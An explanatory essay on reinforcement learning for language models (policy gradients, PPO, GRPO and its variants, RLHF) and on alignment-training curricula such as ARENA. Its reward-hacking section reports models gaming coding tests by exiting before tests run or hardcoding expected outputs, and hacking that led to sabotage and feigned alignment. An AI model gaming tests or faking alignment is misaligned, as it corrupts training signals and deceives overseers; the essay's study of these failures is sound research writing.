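Recurrent networks are also convenient for studying planning, because they can update their state several times before they act. In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained one to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network combines an LSTM with convolutional filters and has no built-in search procedure. Later work found that it solves more levels when it gets extra updates before its first move, which is consistent with planning.

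In 2025 Bush and colleagues tested this with linear probes. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predicted routes appeared before the moves and improved as the network ran more computation steps. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations made the network take different routes, so it was using these plans, not just storing them.

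Alignment researchers care about this because a system that plans could plan towards a goal its developers didn't intend. The Sokoban network is good for practising how to look for plans, since the board provides a label for every square. A language model's plans have no such grid, and finding the right labels for them would be much harder than training the probes.

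## Policy gradients: one late lecture that became central

The Sokoban network learned by reinforcement learning, since nobody labelled the right move for each position. CS231n gave this subject one lecture, near the end of the course. *Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2017) covered Q-learning, policy gradients and actor–critic methods, using examples such as Atari games and Go. Policy gradients have since become a standard part of training language models, while Q-learning is rarely used for this.

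### Deriving the policy gradient

A policy π gives each possible action y a probability, which depends on the weights θ. If the action earns a reward R(y), the expected reward is

J = Σ π(y)·R(y).

Training should change θ to raise J, but the gradient, Σ ∇π(y)·R(y), usually has far too many terms to compute. The derivative of a logarithm gets around this. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y)·∇log π(y):

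∇J = Σ π(y)·R(y)·∇log π(y)

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(y)·∇log π(y) over actions y drawn from the policy, so a sample of actions is enough to estimate it. The REINFORCE algorithm uses this estimate to make well-rewarded actions more probable. The reward doesn't need a derivative, so it can come from a game score, a person or a program that runs tests.

The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the game's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the game's responses drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. The method therefore doesn't require the rules of the game.

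### Why a baseline helps

These estimates are right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy chooses A with probability σ(θ) = 0.5 and B otherwise, and the reward is 11 for A and 10 for B. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a sample of A gives an estimate of 5.5 and a sample of B gives −5. The average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but each estimate is far from it and half have the wrong sign.

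Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards leaves 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Both samples then give exactly 0.25. The average stays the same for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled action, because probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ π(y)·b·∇log π(y) = b·∇Σ π(y) = b·∇1 = 0

The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A simple baseline is the running average of past rewards. An actor–critic method instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the current situation.

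### A whole answer as one action

A language model chooses one token at a time, so each token could count as an action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for treating the whole answer as a single action, because the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so each sampled answer contributes

(R − b)·Σ ∇log π(token).

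Supervised fine-tuning uses the same sum with a weight of 1 for every example answer. Policy-gradient training is therefore much like fine-tuning a model on its own answers, with positive weights for those that score above the baseline and negative weights for those that score below it.

### Rewards from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings.

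A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state into a score r, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

σ(r₁ − r₂).

With scores of 2 for answer 1 and 1 for answer 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers answer 1 is 73%. If they do prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. This is logistic regression again, except that training also changes the model that produces the scores.

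Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so OpenAI put all the pairs for a prompt into the same batch. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so another contractor would have labeled many pairs differently. In the last step, OpenAI used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train the model to score well on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty to limit over-optimization.

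### Rewards from checkable answers

For mathematics and code, a program can replace the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewarding a model for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests, and also for using the right format. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, with these rewards and without fine-tuning on example answers. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

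R1's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a model can find ways to score well without reasoning well. They used such reward models to make R1 more helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, since longer training with them could lead to the same problem.

### PPO's clipping

Producing answers is expensive, so developers like to take several training steps on the same batch. After the first step, however, the answers come from an outdated policy, and further steps can change it far too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore track the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability, and maximize

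min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" limits ρ to the given range. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and an action had a probability of 0.5. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.6 earns nothing more. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.4 earns nothing more. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, because it keeps the unclipped term and lets training correct the mistake.

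Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

Clipping seems to matter less when training starts from a good language model. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on preference tuning, clipping affected under 5% of the loss, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Simple policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. A pretrained model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic than those of a robot policy that starts with random weights. But clipping may still matter in long reasoning runs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the clipping range, ε, was crucial and that a low value made the model worse. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which is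 an extremely loose limit.

### GRPO and its repairs

PPO's critic is typically about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the critic with a group of answers to the same question:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, using 64 answers per question.

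Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that two divisions in GRPO distort training. One of them, the division by the standard deviation, gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Verma gives the example of a group with seven right answers and one wrong, or the reverse. Its standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing triples the advantages, while in an evenly split group it only doubles them.

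GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the growth. They also found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

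The remaining method is close to the one in the 2017 lecture. The group mean includes the answer being judged, so strictly it isn't a valid baseline, but this only changes the scale of the advantage. In the example, if a correct answer is left out of the mean, the other three average 1/3, and its advantage is 2/3 instead of 1/2. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two versions always differ by the same factor for a given group size, which is 4/3 for a group of four.

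*DAPO* (2025) made different changes and tested them by adding one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter base model.

| Change to GRPO | Reason | AIME 2024 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning can fail only because it is long | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | Unlikely tokens could hardly become more probable | 38 |
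| Add a penalty that grows near the length limit | It discourages excessive length gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers counted for less | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | Their advantages are all zero, so they teach nothing | 50 |

Each score depends on the changes above it, so the table doesn't show what each change would achieve alone. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, because a reasoning model has to move a long way from its starting point. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three methods to the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO skips groups where it is zero.

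### Q-learning, replay buffers and games

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It trains a network towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The Atari network in the 2017 lecture had one output per control, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A language model would need a value for every token in its vocabulary, and with a reward only at the end, almost every target would be another of the network's own guesses. A pretrained model is also already a decent policy, which policy gradients can improve directly.

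A replay buffer stores old experience so that an agent can train on random samples of it. Atari agents needed one because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Language-model developers have less need for one because each batch contains many different questions, and policy gradients work best with fresh answers. *DeepSeekMath* still used a little replay, mixing in 10% old data as it continued to update its reward model.

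Some of this is still worth teaching. Li and colleagues used Q-learning to introduce the critic, and to understand PPO, or why GRPO could drop the critic, a student needs to know what a critic predicts. The same idea helps explain some newer reward models, which predict at every token whether the answer will be correct. Small games also make it easy to see what an agent has learned. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid games, to study language models.

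### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

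Checkable rewards were supposed to help with this, and they probably do for mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The reward for code is harder to protect because it depends on tests, and a model may be able to tamper with them or find the solution somewhere.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The system prompt included hints about both tricks, so the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided. Training lasted 24 steps of four problems each. A control model was trained in the same environment with the loopholes closed, which helps separate the effects of hacking from those of reinforcement learning in general.

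The researchers trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, to test whether hacking leads to emergent misalignment even if a model has learned to regard it as acceptable. The training did not prevent the misalignment. The concern dates to 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), found that hacks learned in production coding environments led to broader misalignment, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned.

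A hack can spread even if it starts out rare. Suppose a problem is impossible to solve honestly and 1% of answers use a hack. A group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one hack. If exactly one answer hacks the test, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so GRPO gives the hack an advantage of 3.9 and every honest attempt −0.26. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the hack's advantage would be 0.94. Strongly reinforcing a rare success is useful when it is a real solution to a hard problem, but GRPO reinforces a hack just as strongly. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict before training when hacking will take over, which it defines as the first step where at least half of the sampled answers hack. The hack's initial frequency helps predict this, but the training dynamics matter too.

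Developers now put a lot of effort into closing loopholes. *Avalon-M1* reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during a single training run, although the developers had already audited the environments. One environment revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the official fix in the project's version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that installed a newer version of a program to copy its published fix. Its developers had a separate "hack agent" attack each environment, and they kept making repairs until the agent found no more loopholes. As with defences for image models, this shows only that one particular attacker failed. *Avalon-M1* also lists a MiMo coding environment that contained reference solutions, though the hack agent may not have checked that one.

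Researchers who study how hacking starts also have to choose their model carefully, because a recent model might have learned to hack, or to avoid hacking, before the experiment began. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, two small models released before training with checkable rewards became routine.

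## What alignment training programmes kept and dropped

Programmes that train new alignment researchers last only a few weeks, so their curricula are some evidence of which old lessons the organisers find useful. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a London bootcamp that takes about 30 people at a time, has the most detailed public records of these programmes. In 2026 it still taught convolutional networks, even though hardly any of its participants will go on to study them.

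### ARENA's first week

ARENA scheduled three editions for 2026, each with an optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks. For the January edition, ARENA (2026) lists the week's topics as PyTorch, basic neural networks, residual networks, CNNs, optimization, backpropagation, and Weights & Biases, a tool for tracking training runs. The list for the edition that began in May is identical (ARENA, 2026). For October, ARENA (2026) announced much the same week, plus two older kinds of generative model (GANs and VAEs), and recommended it even to people who already know the fundamentals. None of these lists includes recurrent networks, word vectors or support vector machines.

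The week has hardly changed since 2023. In that year's ARENA materials, participants wrote their own convolution functions, fine-tuned a residual network, searched for good training settings and built their own backpropagation. The week was compulsory then and took up 5 of the 24 teaching days. It now takes up 5 of 20 for those who attend.

The convolutional networks are probably there for practice in handling large arrays of numbers, which both writing a convolution by hand and most interpretability code require. Residual networks also introduce the idea behind the residual stream. The first exercise listed in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, an online version of ARENA's fundamentals, is on ray tracing, a way of drawing pictures by following rays of light. It is even further from language models than convolutional networks are, and is probably also there as practice with arrays.

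Habit may also be part of the explanation, as it seems to be at Stanford. The October 2026 announcement includes a promise to teach participants to use "GPT-3 and 4" to speed up their learning, so nobody can have revised that part of the description for years. The exercises also have a long history. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, reports that the 2023 curriculum drew on an earlier bootcamp by the safety organization Redwood Research and a reading list by the researcher Jacob Hilton.

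### What participants say they learned

ARENA asked participants to rate their own skills out of 10 before the programme and again on its last day.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped the first week | 6 of 29 | 2 of 27 |
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's material alone | 1.6 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

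These ratings are weak evidence about the first week, because participants gave the second rating after the whole programme. By then they had also built a transformer, trained game-playing agents and finished a project, all in PyTorch. The January averages also include the six people who skipped the week.

Those six could have served as a rough comparison group, but ARENA doesn't report their ratings separately. If they improved by 2 points on fundamentals from the later weeks alone, the other 23 must have improved by about 2.6 for the average improvement to be 2.5, so the first week would account for only about 0.6 points. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who skip the basics probably start with higher ratings and have less room to improve.

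People's standards can also shift as they learn. In the May edition, most participants later thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Testing participants before and after the programme would avoid this. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that they wanted ways to measure learning other than self-reports, but both 2026 reports still rely mainly on surveys.

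The estimates of self-study time are even less reliable. The first week covered the same topics in both editions, yet its estimate rose from 1.6 weeks to 2.6. The interpretability week gained topics, yet its estimate fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4. The estimates seem to depend more on who answered than on what they studied. The January group had more experienced software engineers, while the May group had more doctoral students, many from fields such as epidemiology and particle physics. This difference in backgrounds would also explain why fewer people skipped the fundamentals in May, and why five people named them as their favourite part of the course, up from one in January.

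Job outcomes don't settle the question yet. Six of the May participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had received their offers before the programme started.

### How quickly the later weeks change

Both reports warn that state-of-the-art techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months". The topic lists allow a rough check.

| Week | Topics listed in January | Added by May | Removed by May |
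| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentals | 7 | None | None |
| Transformers and interpretability | 9 | Activation oracles, attribution graphs | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | None |
| Evaluations | 6 | AI control | None |

(An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.)

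The three later weeks grew from 23 topics to 27 in under five months, while the fundamentals stayed the same. ARENA also added a chapter called Alignment Science, with five sets of exercises on subjects such as emergent misalignment and interpreting reasoning models. Each set is meant to take one or two days.

The later material changes much faster than the first week, but every change up to May was an addition. This suggests that new techniques appear every few months and older ones become less important without becoming worthless, since any that became useless within months should have been dropped. Adding material without removing any also makes the course harder to finish. Some participants in the May edition said that they or others had got through only about half of the interpretability material, and one asked whether interpretability should get less time now that companies' priorities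 are shifting.

ARENA may have dropped some topics by October. Its outline no longer lists deep Q-learning, sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs, and it adds LoRA and GRPO. Dropping Q-learning would make sense for a course about language models. But the outline comes from an announcement, which is usually less complete than a report written afterwards, and ARENA says in it that the programme will be broadly the same as in May.

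ARENA has dropped a whole chapter before. In 2023 it spent four days on training at scale, or spreading training over many processors. Participants gave the chapter's structure a median rating of 5 out of 10, and O'Rourke and McDougall decided to move its most important parts into other chapters. They also noted that fewer people had tested the material in advance, so the low rating doesn't show that the subject was a poor choice.

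### How little a beginner needs

Neel Nanda has long argued that people prepare too much. Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, written in 2022, say that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need and that this discourages them from trying. Their list is short:

- **Mathematics:** linear algebra, basic probability, gradients and the chain rule. The student should see that backpropagation is just the chain rule applied to functions of many variables.
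- **Programming:** Python and enough PyTorch to run a linear regression on a GPU.
- **Machine learning:** a "rough grounding", for which one long video is enough.
- **Transformers:** a thorough understanding, which the student can test by filling in the missing code of a small GPT-2.

Nanda and Smith call fast.ai, a popular free course in deep learning, "a fair bit more effort than is necessary". They leave out convolutional and recurrent networks, and say students can mostly ignore even the distinction between encoders and decoders, which mattered for translation.

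In his 2025 guide, Nanda says beginners who already know Python and the main ideas of machine learning should spend at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, on the basics, and then start research projects that take one to five days each. Linear algebra is still essential, but he advises against studying other areas of mathematics in any depth. He recommends several of ARENA's chapters on transformers and interpretability but none from its first week.

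Nanda also names four interpretability techniques that a beginner should be able to code: activation patching, linear probes, using an existing sparse autoencoder, and looking at the inputs that activate a feature most. He evidently thinks people can learn to use linear probes and find strongly activating inputs without studying the image networks that researchers first used these techniques on. ARENA's interpretability week also teaches probes directly on language models.

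Nanda recommends starting research early because a project shows people what they still need to learn. Someone who reads for months first can't tell which details will matter. His guide also calls several popular research topics fads, including some he had worked on, such as small refinements to sparse autoencoders. A student who spent a year preparing for one of these might have finished just as other researchers were losing interest.

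Hilton released his curriculum in 2022, before publishing the study of reward over-optimization with Gao and Schulman later that year. The curriculum is a set of papers and exercises on the parts of deep learning most relevant to aligning language models. Hilton wrote it for readers who were new to deep learning but already knew the basics, and he still expected most of them to find it quite hard, especially without a mentor. Nanda and Smith say it contains "a lot more content than you strictly need", though they think parts of it are worth doing. ARENA dealt with the difficulty by putting a week of basics before material at roughly this level.

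### The case for broader foundations

Some alignment research requires more mathematics. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, works on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a call for applicants to a mentoring programme, the center wants people with a strong background in mathematics for mostly theoretical projects. One possible project is developing methods to estimate a network's average output from its structure. Nanda's advice to skip most mathematics would be bad for these applicants, but he was writing for people who want to run experiments.

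Another argument is that people understand a system better if they have built it. Stanford makes this case for CS336, its language-modelling course, which was inspired by courses where students write a whole operating system. In 2023, ARENA participants who had hoped to learn about large-scale training or learning from human feedback complained that they had learned only a little, because the exercises used ready-made libraries that hid the important details. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to have participants build more themselves. Nanda accepts this argument for transformers, so the disagreement is mostly about how much else is worth building.

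I find a third argument more persuasive. Nanda's plan relies on people noticing what they don't know, which works for techniques but less well for precautions. Someone who needs activation patching and has never learned it will get stuck and look it up. But test data leaking into training makes results look better, so someone who has never heard of leakage won't get stuck. A researcher who switches to LoRA without raising the learning rate can likewise conclude that a model resists a harmful dataset without noticing the mistake.

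This supports teaching the old checks thoroughly, but not the whole of an old course. Held-out data, simple baselines and a search over learning rates take a few days to learn, and a student can practise them on probes as well as on image classifiers. Nanda tells beginners to list the ways a hypothesis could be false before testing it, but their lists are limited by which mistakes they have heard of. A mentor can fill some of the gaps, and Nanda recommends finding one.

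### When an agent writes the training code

ARENA reports that its participants in May most often asked for more material on using coding agents, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, and AI control, rather than on fundamentals.

Researchers can now get working training code from agents without knowing how to write it, which weakens one reason for learning to write it but strengthens the reasons for learning to check it. Many mistakes in interpretability work produce no error message, and Nanda's guide gives several examples. If a researcher formats a conversation slightly differently from the conversations in a model's training data, the model may perform only a little worse, which is easy to miss but can still corrupt the results. He suggests comparing the model's scores with those its developer published.

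His exercise with happy and sad prompts contains another trap. Activations at the first token of a prompt are often unusually large, so the researcher should leave that token out of the averages. Suppose that, along some direction, the first token has a value of 100 and every other token has a value of 1. Averaged over all tokens, a happy prompt of 10 tokens gives

(100 + 9·1) / 10 = 10.9,

and a sad prompt of 20 tokens gives

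(100 + 19·1) / 20 = 5.95.

Subtracting one from the other gives 4.95 for "happiness", although the two prompts differ only in length. Code with this mistake runs without errors. A person could catch it by testing whether the direction also separates long neutral prompts from short ones. Thinking of that test requires knowing what might go wrong, but no skill at writing PyTorch.

There is some experimental evidence that relying on AI makes people worse at finding errors. In a randomized trial that Shen and Tamkin published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed a task with a Python library they didn't know. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The engineers with the assistant didn't finish the task significantly faster.

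This evidence is limited. The trial tested one library and one short task, and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens over months of work. The participants used a chat assistant, not an agent that runs experiments on its own. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write everything, but they chose their own approach, and the more curious engineers may have done better anyway.

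Nanda's advice from 2025 is consistent with the trial. He tells people to use AI heavily for research code but to write their own answers to ARENA's exercises, using AI only as a tutor. He also recommends rewriting important experiments by hand before publishing if an AI wrote most of the code. Rewriting by hand was reasonable when a project involved a few hundred lines, but it is much less practical now that agents can do a day's work in a single run. An independent implementation by another agent may be the best available substitute, though both agents could make the same mistake, especially if they start from the same flawed description of the experiment.

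The quick checks from the old courses are useful because they let a researcher test an agent's code without reading all of it. The researcher can ask the agent to show, for instance, that a network can memorize 20 examples or that a probe fails when the labels are shuffled. Someone who has never trained a network can learn these checks in an afternoon. Working out why a check failed takes more understanding, and implementing backpropagation or a small transformer by hand is probably still a good way to gain it.

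### What programmes and employers test

ARENA applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and attend an interview. The assessment for the January edition resembled LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles. In its October announcement, ARENA asks for good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, but not for knowledge of old network designs. Successful applicants get about eight hours of preparatory work. Short puzzles are among the easiest tasks for an AI model, so ARENA probably now learns more from the interview than from the puzzles.

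Employers seem to want evidence harder to fake. According to Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, the best evidence is a research project the applicant has finished and published. He looks for people who can design experiments and find the flaws in their own results. But one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers is weak engineering, meaning that they struggle to work in a large, complicated codebase. He expected AI to take over simple programming well before this kind of work.

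This was one manager's view in September 2025. Agents have since rewritten some very large programs with little supervision, so the deeper kind may not be safe from automation for long. ARENA's exercises offer limited preparation for it because they are short and come with tests, while a large codebase contains years of other people's decisions. Nanda's only suggestion is to work in one, ideally alongside a more experienced programmer.
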